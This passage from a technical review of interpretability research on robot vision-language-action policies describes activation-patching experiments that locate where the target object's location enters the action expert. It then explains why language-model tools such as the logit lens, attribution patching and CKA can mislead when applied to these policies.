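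In comparison A, the fruits are swapped in the donor run, and its instruction names the banana. If the copied activation carries the layout, the original run still targets the apple but now locates it on the right. If it carries the request, the original run targets the banana, which is on the right in its own scene. If it carries the target location, nothing changes, because both runs were heading left.

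In B, only the request changes. In C, the request stays the same and the fruits trade places. Copying the target location sends the arm right in both cases. Copying the request also sends it right in B, as does copying the layout in C. Copying the layout in B or the request in C has no effect.

Because there are only two objects and two places, every comparison leaves exactly one variable unchanged. Changing either the layout or the request moves the target to the other place, so changing both leaves it where it was.

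No single comparison can identify the variable, because in each one two of the three variables would turn the arm. A turn to the right in B, for example, could mean "banana" or "right". If an activation carries only one variable, any two comparisons are enough to identify it, and the third is a check. But an activation that carries both the layout and the request would produce the same results as $G$ alone (left, right and right), because the original run could compute the donor's target location from the two together.

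In Grant and colleagues' injection experiments, the arm may simply have replayed recorded motor commands, which weakened their evidence. Comparison A also rules out this explanation, because the arm moves left in both unpatched runs. If a patch makes the arm move right, it cannot have copied that movement from either run.

### Measuring how far the arm turns

A patch may turn the arm only part of the way. The researchers therefore compare three paths of the robot's hand: the original path $p$, the path after patching $p'$, and a reference path $r$ to the other object in the same scene. The shift measure $E$ is the share of the distance from $p$ to $r$ that the patch covers. As a projection, it is

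$$E = \frac{(p'-p)\cdot(r-p)}{\lVert r-p\rVert^2}.$$

If the reference path differs by 40 centimetres and the patch moves the arm 28 centimetres towards it, $E$ is $28 \times 40 / 40^2 = 0.7$. An $E$ of 0 means the arm does not move towards the other object, and 1 means it moves as far in that direction as the reference path does. If the patch also raised the hand by 10 centimetres at right angles to that direction, $E$ would still be 0.7, because such movement does not count. As a check, the researchers also measured the distance between $p$ and $p'$ in all directions, and found that patching what the expert reads had its strongest effects at the same layers.

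The researchers recorded 13 pairs of household objects in two layouts each, giving 26 scenes. Each scene has two possible instructions, so each object pair gives four inputs. These form six input pairs, two for each of the three comparisons. Using every input pair in both directions gives 156 combinations of original and donor across the 13 object pairs. Testing these with eight noise samples, at many layers and token positions in three policies, took more than 775,000 interventions. This many interventions make the averages precise, but the evidence comes from only 13 pairs of objects.

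### What the action expert reads

The first experiment changed only what the action expert receives from the backbone. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) connected each of the backbone's 36 layers to the matching layer of the action expert, a layer-by-layer design like the one in π0.5. They did this because they expected a single connection at the end of the backbone to compress the information too much. MolmoBot also has 36 such connections.

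If $c_\ell$ stands for what expert layer $\ell$ receives, the patch replaces it at a chosen set of layers $J$ and leaves the backbone's own computation alone:

$$c_\ell \leftarrow c_\ell^{\text{donor}}, \qquad \ell \in J.$$

The researchers patched one connection at a time, then three neighbouring ones together. In all three policies, the effects in B and C were concentrated in one to three connections in the middle to late part of the network. These were at layers 14 to 16 of 18 in π0.5 and layers 23 to 25 of 36 in MolmoBot. In comparison A, $E$ was at most 0.022 in size for every connection and every group of three, which is less than a centimetre on a distance of 40 centimetres.

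This pattern fits the target location, but it would also appear if the expert received the layout and the request separately and combined them itself. To test this second possibility, the researchers patched only some of the backbone's tokens at the same layers. If the image tokens supplied the layout and the noun supplied the request, patching either alone should turn the arm in comparison A. Patching the image tokens, the noun or all of the text gave an $E$ of at most 0.05 in A, compared with 0.42 to 0.88 in B and C.

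The test makes it unlikely that the expert receives the layout through image tokens and the request through the noun. It is less conclusive about the rest of the text. If other text tokens contained both the layout and the request in separate directions, patching all the text would transfer both together and produce no effect in A. Ruling this out would require patching individual directions within those tokens.

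The narrow band is also not the only route. When the researchers patched every connection except the strongest one or three, the shift was much smaller than when they patched all of them, but still appreciable. The remaining connections therefore have some influence together, though each has little by itself.

In π0.5, reading the target at layers 14 to 16 seems to leave the expert few layers to plan the movement in each pass, but the expert runs ten times for each chunk of actions. After the first denoising step, the partly formed movement is already biased towards the target, and even the expert's first layer receives that movement as input at the next step.

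Wulff and Cangelosi found a less concentrated pattern in π0.5's expert, where changes to the instruction had their strongest effects in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. The two results do not directly conflict. Wulff and Cangelosi patched the output of the expert's own attention, which includes information passed between its action tokens, and measured any change in how well the output matched a demonstration. An early layer could affect the movement, and therefore this match, without selecting the target. They also used a policy fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, where many instructions name several objects and steps.

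Another result from November gives the late layers limited support. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) improved π0.5 on five LIBERO tasks through trial and error, training only one layer of the policy at a time. Training layer 14 of the expert worked about as well as training all the transformer layers, and layers 13 to 16 were all competitive. But on one task the paper lists in detail, success ranged only from 88% to 95% across all 18 expert layers, so the overlap with layers 14 to 16 is weak evidence about where the expert reads. A layer can also be a good place to correct a movement without being where the target enters.

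The depth of the band probably differs between designs. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports patching experiments on four policies, including π0.5 and SmolVLA. The experiments identified a bottleneck through which task information controls the action in a particular model, but no equivalent point common to every architecture.

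### How the backbone finds the target

The second experiment traced where the target location comes from. The researchers replaced the residual-stream vectors of a group of tokens $T$ at one backbone layer and let all later layers continue from the changed state:

$$z_{\ell,T} \leftarrow z_{\ell,T}^{\text{donor}}.$$

The results across the three comparisons were as follows:

| Tokens and depth | Arm turns in A | Arm turns in B | Arm turns in C | Variable |
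|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, early layers | yes | no | yes | layout |
| Target noun, early layers | yes | yes | hardly, in MolmoAct2 | requested object |
| Text, later layers | hardly | yes | yes | target location |
| Image, middle layers of π0.5 | less and less | yes | yes | target location |

Patching early image tokens brought $E$ close to 1 for one camera in each model, the outside camera in MolmoAct2 and the wrist camera in π0.5 and MolmoBot. The effect faded in deeper layers, as one would expect if the network had already used the layout by then.

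The early noun gives the clearest evidence that a token carries the identity of an object. In comparison A, the donor's banana is on the left, but copying the donor's noun vector sends the original arm to the banana on the right. So the vector specifies an object, which the rest of the network then finds in the current image, rather than the banana's location in the donor scene. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports that editing a few features of the noun causes a similar redirection in MolmoAct2.

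In later layers, the text tokens contain information that depends on the image. Comparison C shows this most clearly because both runs have the same instruction. Any difference between their text vectors must come from the scene, and patching those vectors sends the arm to the other place. In comparison A, the same patch has little effect, so the vectors no longer direct the arm to a particular object.

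The location is spread over several tokens, including some that seem unrelated to it. The researchers searched for small groups of MolmoAct2's text tokens that, when patched alone, kept most of the effect of patching all the text in C. At layer 18, four tokens kept 89% of the effect: the target noun, the full stop after the task sentence, the "The" that follows it, and a "the" in "the current state of the robot". The noun carries the object's identity in early layers and helps to carry its location later. At layers 19 to 21, it took 10 or 11 tokens to keep 76% to 77%. By layer 22, a marker that prompts the model to output an action accounted for most of the effect, together with four tokens at sentence boundaries.

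The researchers tested these groups on three new noise samples, where the groups kept 72% to 90% of the effect, but did not test them on new objects. The sizes of the groups also depend on the rule that a group must keep at least 75% of the effect. The general finding that location information is found at function words and punctuation is still useful, because someone who probed only the noun at layer 20 would miss much of that information.

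### Why π0.5 also uses its image tokens

The difference between π0.5 and the other two policies comes from their attention masks. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, as in OpenVLA, image tokens cannot attend to the instruction, so patching them has no effect in comparison B, where the images are identical.

The mask in π0.5 has no such restriction. When the researchers copied image vectors from the middle layers in comparison B, the arm turned to the other object. Both runs had received the same pictures, so those vectors must have contained information about the request. Together with the effect in C and the decline in A, this suggests that by that point the image tokens indicate where the requested object is, in addition to describing the table.

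Grant and colleagues' edits to π0.5's instruction tokens failed in the middle layers, and this result supports the explanation that the goal had already reached the image tokens by that point. The result also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that cutting π0.5's image tokens off from the instruction left the model unable to reach moved objects.

The mask allows π0.5 to store the request in image tokens but does not force it to, and π0.5 also differs from the other policies in its backbone and training data. The training data seem to matter less for the general pattern. MolmoBot learned only from simulated demonstrations and MolmoAct2 from real ones, yet their patching results were very similar except for the preferred camera.

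An earlier patching test on OpenVLA had a much weaker result. *STAGE* (2026) reports that, in 100 examples where the requested target changed, copying layer 16 activations from the run with the other target moved the action towards that run's action only 37% of the time. The patched actions differed from the original ones by 1.135 on average, almost as much as the two unpatched actions differed from each other (1.290), so the patch clearly changed the actions, but usually not towards the other run's action. Testing one layer is not enough to conclude that OpenVLA lacks a usable representation of the target, but the result is a reason not to assume that every policy has one that is so easy to transfer.

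### Finding a letter instead of a fruit

The same division appears in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that does not control a robot. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed the model pictures of a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The requested shape corresponds to $S$, the arrangement of the shapes to $V$, and the panel containing that shape to $G$.

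Because the row has several panels, the researchers could choose pairs of runs in which copying the request, the layout or the chosen panel each leads to a different letter, so a single comparison is enough to tell the three apart. The robot experiment needs three comparisons because it has only two fruits in two places. A table with four or five objects would make a similar single comparison possible for a robot.

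Gandikota and colleagues also identified parts of the attention mechanism that combine the two kinds of information. At the word for the shape, they replaced the queries of eight attention heads with those from the other run. In 81.0% of cases, the model then gave the letter from the panel of its own picture that contained the other run's shape, so the queries encode which shape is requested. When they instead replaced the image keys in eight heads with those from the other run, the model searched the other run's layout for its own shape in 83.1% of cases, so the keys encode the layout.

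Replacing both queries and keys transferred the chosen panel in 95.0% of cases. This shows one way a network can compute $V(S)$. The query specifies a star, and the best-matching key belongs to the panel that contains it. The result also confirms that transferring the request and the layout together looks the same as transferring the location, even with more than two places. The robot experiment patched whole token vectors, so it does not show whether π0.5 or MolmoAct2 uses similar attention heads.

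### Removing most of the connections

If the expert needs only a few connections to the backbone, a policy should work without the others. The researchers tested this by training versions of MolmoBot whose expert could read only selected backbone layers. They evaluated each version in 3,000 simulated episodes, split equally among picking up an object, putting one object into another and putting one object next to another.

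| Layers the expert can read | Success |
|---|---|
| all 36 | 46.9% |
| 23 to 25 | 46.7% |
| 24 | 44.5% |
| 12 | 17.8% |

The rates are below 50% even with all connections because the tasks are difficult, with unfamiliar houses and objects. On a related set of tests in *MolmoB0T*, π0.5 averaged 10% as released and 36% after fine-tuning on MolmoBot's data.

The difference between 46.9% and 46.7% could easily be due to chance. With 3,000 episodes each, and treating the two sets as independent, the uncertainty in the difference is about 2.5 percentage points either way. The restricted policy could therefore be slightly worse, but not much worse.

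By itself, this would be weak evidence for a special interface. *Drop-Then-Recovery* describes removing blocks from robot policies and fine-tuning what is left, and reports that the language backbones are highly redundant, so a policy may recover from many kinds of cuts. The version that reads only layer 12 is the important control because it also keeps a single connection but does badly. The fairest comparison is with the layer 24 version, at 44.5%, since both started from the released MolmoBot and received the same 50,000 steps of further training.

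The failure at layer 12 fits the patching results if the backbone has not yet computed the target location there. The expert could have combined the layout and the request itself, but it evidently did not learn to do so well enough. The policy that reads layer 12 may instead fail because it uses only the first third of its backbone and so recognises objects less well. Also comparing layer 24 with the last layer would help show whether the policy needs a particular layer or just enough layers.

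Reading only layers 23 to 25 cuts the estimated computation for each chunk of actions by 33%, from 11.93 to 7.96 trillion operations, and the measured delay from 311 to 209 milliseconds. Half of the computation saved comes from stopping the backbone after layer 25, and the other half from removing 33 connections that the expert would otherwise process at each of ten denoising steps. Part of this second half could be saved without removing any connections, because the released code recomputes the expert's projections of the backbone's 928 tokens at every step, although they stay the same. The researchers expect only a slight saving from storing the projections. But by their figures, the projections account for most of the 2.13 trillion operations in these connections, so storing them should save at least about 1 trillion.

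For π0.5 the estimated saving is only 5%, because its expert reads keys and values that the backbone has to compute anyway. The researchers fine-tuned one version of π0.5 with all connections and one with only the connections at layers 14 to 16, then tested each in 100 trials on a real robot. The restricted version succeeded in 67 trials and the version with all connections in 64.

| Task | Trials | All 18 layers | Layers 14 to 16 |
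|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit into a basket | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Marker into a mug | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Stack three bowls | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| One of four named objects into a bin | 40 | 19 | 24 |

With 100 trials each, the restricted policy could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points worse to 16 better, so the experiment rules out only a large drop in performance. The last row is the most relevant to object selection, and the restricted policy showed no sign of following the instruction less well there. It also completed its successful trials faster, with median times averaging 26.5 seconds across tasks, compared with 34.9. The researchers suggest that layers 14 to 16 may be less prone to overfitting, but they did not test this.

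These results confirm that a few connections at the right depth can give the expert enough information for whole tasks, including grasping and placing. Training could have rerouted information through the remaining layers in each restricted policy, so the released policies may also use other connections.

### Coordinates, motor plans and later moments

The same reservation applies to the patching results, which cover only the first timestep of an episode. At that point the arm is always in the same position and both objects are in view, so the researchers could build runs that differ only in the layout and the request. A few seconds later, the hand may cover the apple, and the policy may need other information to close the gripper. The researchers argue that the restricted policies could not have finished their tasks if later stages relied on very different connections. This argument is plausible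 for the retrained policies but less certain for the original ones.

A successful patch also shows only that a variable can be transferred at a site, and copies may exist elsewhere. In π0.5, for example, patching either image tokens or text tokens can redirect the arm at similar depths, but neither result shows which tokens the policy relies on without patching.

With only two fixed places, the target location could be a coordinate, a left-right distinction, or a plan for the movement itself. The arm starts from the same position in every pair of runs, so each target always comes with the same initial movement. This brings back the problem of replayed movements, which comparison A had removed. The early noun and image patches produce a movement that neither run contained, but the later patches send the arm where it was already going in the donor run.

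Giving the two runs different starting positions could show whether the patch transfers a coordinate or a plan. Suppose the robot's hand starts above the centre of the table in the donor run and moves 20 centimetres right to the banana, but starts 10 centimetres further right in the original run. The arm should move 10 centimetres right and stop at the banana's position if the patch transfers a coordinate, or move 20 centimetres and overshoot if it transfers a plan.

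The method also requires a policy that moves toward the requested object in both layouts, because otherwise there is no correct path to use as a reference. After a swap, versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO often go to where the object was during training. For such a policy, comparison C could show whether information about the new layout never reaches the later text and image tokens, or reaches them but is overridden by the trained movement in the expert.

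## Where tools from language models fail on robot policies, 2026

Probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders all came to robot policies from research on language models. Goyal's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, an ICML workshop paper from July 2026, lists seven properties of text models that such tools rely on. These include a single residual stream, a single matrix that turns activations into words, layers of uniform design, one forward pass per output, and a target token to check the answer against. Goyal sorts VLAs into seven architecture types and finds that each type lacks between two and six of the seven properties. When a property is missing, the tools still return plausible numbers, but these no longer have the same meaning as in a language model.

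Buurmeijer and colleagues likewise warn that findings about language models "do not trivially transfer" to VLAs. Sparse autoencoders have failed in two known cases, when trained on averaged action tokens and when used in OpenVLA, which has discrete action bins.

### Two streams and no vocabulary

In a language model, every layer adds to the same residual stream. If a researcher replaces all the token vectors at one layer with those from another run, the remaining layers must produce the other run's output. This doesn't hold for π0.5's action expert, because each of its layers also reads from the backbone. For example, a researcher could take a "pick up the apple" run and, on the first denoising step, replace the expert's whole stream at layer 10 with the stream from a "pick up the banana" run. The arm may still go to the apple, because the expert reads the target mainly at layers 14 to 16,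 where the backbone still supplies the apple's location. This would show that the target had not yet entered the expert at layer 10, but not whether the policy represents it elsewhere.

The logit lens is a popular way to follow a language model's prediction through its layers. It applies the model's final output step to the state $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), with LN for the final normalisation and $W_U$ for the matrix that turns a vector into scores for words,

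$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big).$$

Even in text models, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may overwrite the word that ranks highest at layer 10. In π0.5's expert there are no words to rank. Its last layer gives a velocity, which is hard to interpret without the noise. If the right sideways movement is −0.4, the correct velocity is −1.2 from noise of 0.8 and +0.5 from noise of −0.9. A lens that showed only the velocity would suggest opposite movements. One has to convert it into an estimate of the finished action,

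$$\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v,$$

which gives −0.4 in both cases.

Jiang and colleagues adapted the idea into an "action lens", which applies the policy's own output stage to every layer of the expert. In π0.5, this stage includes a normalisation that differs at each of the ten denoising steps. With 18 layers, the lens therefore gives 180 intermediate predictions for one chunk of actions. In GR00T N1.7, which has 32 layers and four denoising steps, it gives 128.

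Jiang and colleagues kept the image fixed, changed the instruction and measured the mean squared difference between the predictions. Random sentences changed the predictions most, followed by the name of another object in the scene, and then by nouns for absent objects. This is good evidence that the instruction affects the expert's computation. But the squared difference doesn't show whether a prediction moved towards a newly requested object, such as milk, or equally far away from it. Training also never required the early layers to work with the final output stage, and Jiang and colleagues treat the results as diagnostics rather than as movements the policy was about to make.

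### Unequal layers, repeated passes and several right answers

Researchers often plot an intervention's effect by layer and look for a peak. In a language model with identical layers, a peak suggests that something important happens at that layer. GR00T N1.7's expert alternates between cross-attention to the backbone and self-attention, and by default it has access to the instruction only at every fourth layer. When Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instruction, the effects rose and fell with this schedule, with an extra peak at layer 5. The peak may only mark the point just after new text has entered. Comparing layers at the same place in the cycle, such as 1, 5 and 9, would be fairer than comparing neighbouring layers.

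Flow matching causes a different problem because it builds an action over repeated passes, so a patch's effect can depend on which pass it changes. For a single correct action $a$, an ideal expert's velocity from a partly formed movement $x$ is $(a-x)/(1-t)$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the finished action. Suppose $a$ is −0.4, the noise is 0.8, and a patch reverses the velocity from −1.2 to +1.2 on just one of ten passes. If the patch is applied on the first pass, the movement goes to 0.92 instead of 0.68, but the other nine passes correct this and the final action is still exactly −0.4. If it is applied on the last pass, the final action is −0.16, which is off by 0.24.

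An action expert choosing between two objects could show the reverse pattern, because a change at an early denoising step may determine which object the robot reaches for. A patching result on such a policy is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which denoising steps they changed.

The right output is also harder to define for a robot policy. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in" has an obvious next word, so a patching study can measure how the score of "Paris" changes. A robot may be able to pass a mug on either side, and squared error against a single demonstration can then rate a collision as better than a safe pass. If the demonstration passes the mug on the left, at −0.4, a policy that passes safely on the right, at +0.4, has a squared error of 0.64, while a policy that drives straight into the mug, at 0, has a squared error of 0.16.

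OpenVLA has fewer of these problems because it has one residual stream and produces one action token per pass. The logit lens can rank its 256 action bins. But scoring only the demonstrated bin as correct would count a neighbouring bin as wrong, even though the two movements are almost the same.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Activation patching requires another forward pass for every place a researcher wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from a gradient. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the two methods in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 random steps from 378 LIBERO-10 demonstrations. They altered the instructions in five ways, illustrated here with an invented example:

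| Alteration of "put the mug on the left plate" | Example | Is the old movement still right? |
|---|---|---|
| synonym | put the cup on the left plate | yes |
| more general word | put the container on the left plate | yes |
| reversed direction | put the mug on the right plate | no |
| object absent from the scene | put the umbrella on the left plate | no |
| empty instruction | – | unspecified |

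For each alteration, they ran the policy with the original instruction and with the altered one. They then copied the original activation $a_\ell^{\text{clean}}$ at layer $\ell$ into the altered run. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the error of the predicted velocity, the effect of the patch is

$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) = \mathcal{M}\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\big) - \mathcal{M}\big(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big).$$

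If the original activation repairs the prediction, the error falls and the effect is negative. Attribution patching replaces this difference with a straight-line estimate, using the slope of the error in the altered run:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) = \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^\top \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}\mathcal{M}.$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many layers there are. Its estimate is accurate if the error changes at a constant rate between an activation's values in the altered and original runs. But suppose an activation has no influence below zero, so that $\mathcal{M}(a) = 1 - \max(0, a)$. If it is −1 in the altered run and 1 in the original, restoring it lowers the error from 1 to 0, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

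The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but in π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. Judging from the reported p-value, there were only about 60 comparisons for π0.5, but even with so few, a correlation near GR00T's is very unlikely. Leaving out the reversed directions raised π0.5's correlation only to 0.097.

The largest disagreements in π0.5 came from reversed directions at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14. There the gradient predicted effects of 0.0002 to 0.0013, whereas the measured effects were roughly −0.05 to −0.35. The estimates were far too small and had the wrong sign. (The paper's discussion of late layers takes a negative value to mean that the altered instruction helped, which contradicts its own formula.)

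Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that non-linear effects accumulate over the layers between the patch and the output. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GR00T has a high correlation even though its expert has 32 layers and π0.5's has 18. GR00T's high correlation may partly come from its attention schedule, since both methods should find larger effects just after information from the backbone enters. A high correlation also does not establish that the two methods agree on the sizes of the effects, although the paper concludes that they do for GR00T. Estimates that were all ten times too small would still have a correlation of 1.

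The finding that language affects π0.5 most strongly in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12 is less certain because it came from attribution patching, which relies on gradients. Wulff and Cangelosi checked only some of the layers with activation patching. Those checks showed broadly similar trends, but a layer that the gradient estimates missed may never have been properly tested. Their finding is therefore weak evidence against the narrow band at layers 14 to 16 that patching with real activations had identified.

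The study also measured error against the original demonstration, which may not distinguish a correct action from a wrong one when the new instruction calls for a different movement. If the demonstration moves toward the left plate at −0.4 and the new instruction names the right plate, a policy that follows the instruction and moves at +0.4 has a squared error of 0.64. A policy that moves too far left, at −1.2, has the same error. The study used only single predictions from recorded steps, so it did not measure whether a robot could complete a task.

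### How a similarity score can miss an important change

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much the altered instructions changed the activations overall. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Let each row of $X$ be an activation under the original instruction and the same row of $Y$ the activation under the altered one, with the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

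$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that it ignores any overall rescaling or rotation of the activations.

In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the prediction, especially at layers 3, 5 and 7, but hardly changed the CKA. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words such as "left" and "right" have very similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. They did not test this explanation, and the properties of CKA alone could produce the same result.

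Consider an expert with only two numbers per activation. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the scene and has no influence on direction. The second is 1 for left and −1 for right. Four inputs cover all the combinations:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1\\ 10 & -1\\ -10 & 1\\ -10 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -1\\ 10 & 1\\ -10 & -1\\ -10 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Reversing the direction in every instruction turns $X$ into $Y$. The arm goes the wrong way every time, but inputs that resembled each other before still do, so the CKA is exactly 1. If the second number were 0 in every row, the CKA would still be 0.99995, because the scene accounts for nearly all the variation.

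Tests on other networks have found the same weakness. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which CKA still indicated high similarity after removing components of a model's activations had lowered its accuracy by over 15 percent. The survey also reports that researchers could change CKA scores to chosen values while barely affecting a model's behavior.

π0.5's CKA stayed high for everything except empty and reversed instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi see this as agreeing with the early claim by Grant and colleagues that fine-tuned policies effectively ignore language. A stable CKA is poor evidence for that claim, which Grant and colleagues have since weakened, because a policy could store the whole instruction in a few directions with little variance.

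The types of alteration are also hard to compare because the test that reversed directions used a different selection of samples from the others. It could only use instructions that contained a direction, and those tasks may be more sensitive to any change in wording. Testing synonyms and empty instructions on the same samples would show whether they are.

### Activations that no ordinary input produces

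A patch can also put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example. Suppose all ordinary activations lie within a circle of radius $r$. The donor's activation is $(r, 0)$ and the original is $(0, r)$. Copying only the first number from the donor gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They also found that steering with average differences and replacing activations with SAE reconstructions both produced unusual activations in practice.

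Patching can make part of an activation unusual, which does no harm if the later layers ignore that part. But it can also activate a pathway that plays no role on ordinary inputs, so that the patch has the predicted effect for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026), the researchers built such hidden pathways into four language models, so they knew which of about 1.4 million interventions depended on them. They then tried to detect the misleading successes by measuring how far the edited activations were from ordinary ones. Two common distance measures had an AUROC of at most 0.62 on any task, and on one task they did worse than guessing.

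An activation's distance from the usual range is a poor guide to whether a patch can be trusted. Most of the activations that Grant and colleagues injected into π0.5 were outside that range, but that alone does not invalidate the experiment.

Liu and Chen propose a better test. They limit every later neuron to the values it takes in ordinary runs with the same output, then measure how much of the patch's effect disappears. The test worked well when a hidden pathway pushed single neurons out of their usual range, but much less well when only the combination of values was unusual. It would also be hard to use on a robot, because no two ordinary runs produce exactly the same continuous movement. Researchers would have to decide how similar two movements must be to count as the same output.

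These pathways were artificial. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on unusual neuron values. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes from one kind of optimised intervention on a grammar task showed the same signs. The problem may be rare for ordinary patches and more common for methods that search for the most effective edit, as several VLA steering methods do.

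### Why separate patches may not add up

Even when every patch is realistic, testing one place at a time may not reveal how two places work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied this in text models in November. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the output when component $A$ has the replacement value $u$ and a later component $B$ has the replacement value $v$, with 0 for an unchanged value. They measure whether the effect of $B$ depends on $A$:

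$$T = \big[Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\big] - \big[Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\big].$$

If $T$ is zero, changing $A$ makes no difference to the effect of $B$. Ordinary patching of $A$ does not give $Y(u,0)$, or $Y(u,v)$ for a freely chosen $v$, because $B$ recomputes its own value after the patch. For an idealised linear connection, Kadu and colleagues prove that single patches can determine only seven combinations of the ten coefficients in a cubic function of two components. For one well-known pair of components in GPT-2 small, the missing interaction was small, at 2.62% of the typical effect in the median run.

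The interaction $T$ can be much larger in a robot policy. Zhang and colleagues' attention knockouts in π0.5 provide all four numbers needed to calculate it, although they blocked routes instead of patching values. The policy reached a moved object in 29 of 200 episodes with both routes open, 0 with the grounding route blocked, 64 with the direct route blocked and 4 with both blocked. Adding the two separate effects, −29 and +35, to the original 29 predicts 35 reaches with both routes blocked, so $T$ is $4 - 35 = -31$. Neither knockout alone would have shown that blocking the direct route helps much only if the grounding route can still carry the object's location to the expert.

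### How a small edit grows during a rollout

An edited action changes where the robot's hand ends up, which changes the next camera image. The policy then reacts to that image as well as to any further edit, so the same first action can lead to a small or a large error. Suppose an edit moves the hand 2 centimetres off course. If the policy removes 30% of the deviation with each chunk of actions, about 0.3 centimetres remain after five chunks. If the policy instead responds to the new view by moving the hand towards another object, and the deviation grows by 30% with each chunk, it reaches 7.4 centimetres.

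*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measured how replacing one input during one phase of a task changes the robot's path, using OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks. The replacements included an average camera image and an empty instruction. The policy then continued from wherever this had left the robot. In one group of tests, the hand's average deviation from its normal path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres. The study compared positions at the same timestep, so some of this deviation may be delay. In another group, the deviation shrank again towards the end.

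Kim and Park then tested whether the immediate change in the action shows which inputs matter for the task. They ranked the inputs, removed the highest-ranked ones and reran the policy. A good ranking should make the policy fail after few removals. Rankings based on the immediate change scored 0.670, and a random order scored 0.278. Their own method, which reruns the policy with many combinations of inputs, scored 0.810. Removing one input at a time and rerunning scored 0.780, so most of the gain on this test came from observing whole rollouts. In the reverse test, which kept only the highest-ranked inputs, removing one input at a time had no such advantage, and all methods did poorly, scoring at most 0.104.

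The most important input also changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. On Goal, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and the robot's measurements of its own state became more important later. This is probably because the arm's position soon shows which task is under way. An experiment at the first timestep may therefore overestimate how much a policy depends on its instruction later.

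A robot arm can deviate far from its normal path and still succeed at its task, so deviation and success need separate measurements. Kim and Park looked at pairs of inputs in which the later one seemed able to substitute for the earlier one. By their criterion, the later input made up for the loss of the earlier one in 81.3% of these pairs, and in 62.5% it did so without bringing the arm back to its original path. The 81.3% figure is less impressive than it looks because they had selected the pairs for this kind of relationship.

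Kim and Park edited inputs rather than activations, but editing an activation also changes what the camera sees next. In Häon and colleagues' speed test, the arm never carried out the edited actions, so the test isolated the immediate effect but could not show whether the policy would have corrected the change or made it worse. In a simulator, researchers can measure both the immediate effect and the policy's later response by saving the state at several moments of an ordinary rollout. From each saved state, they can compare the edited and unedited actions on identical images, then run both versions to the end.
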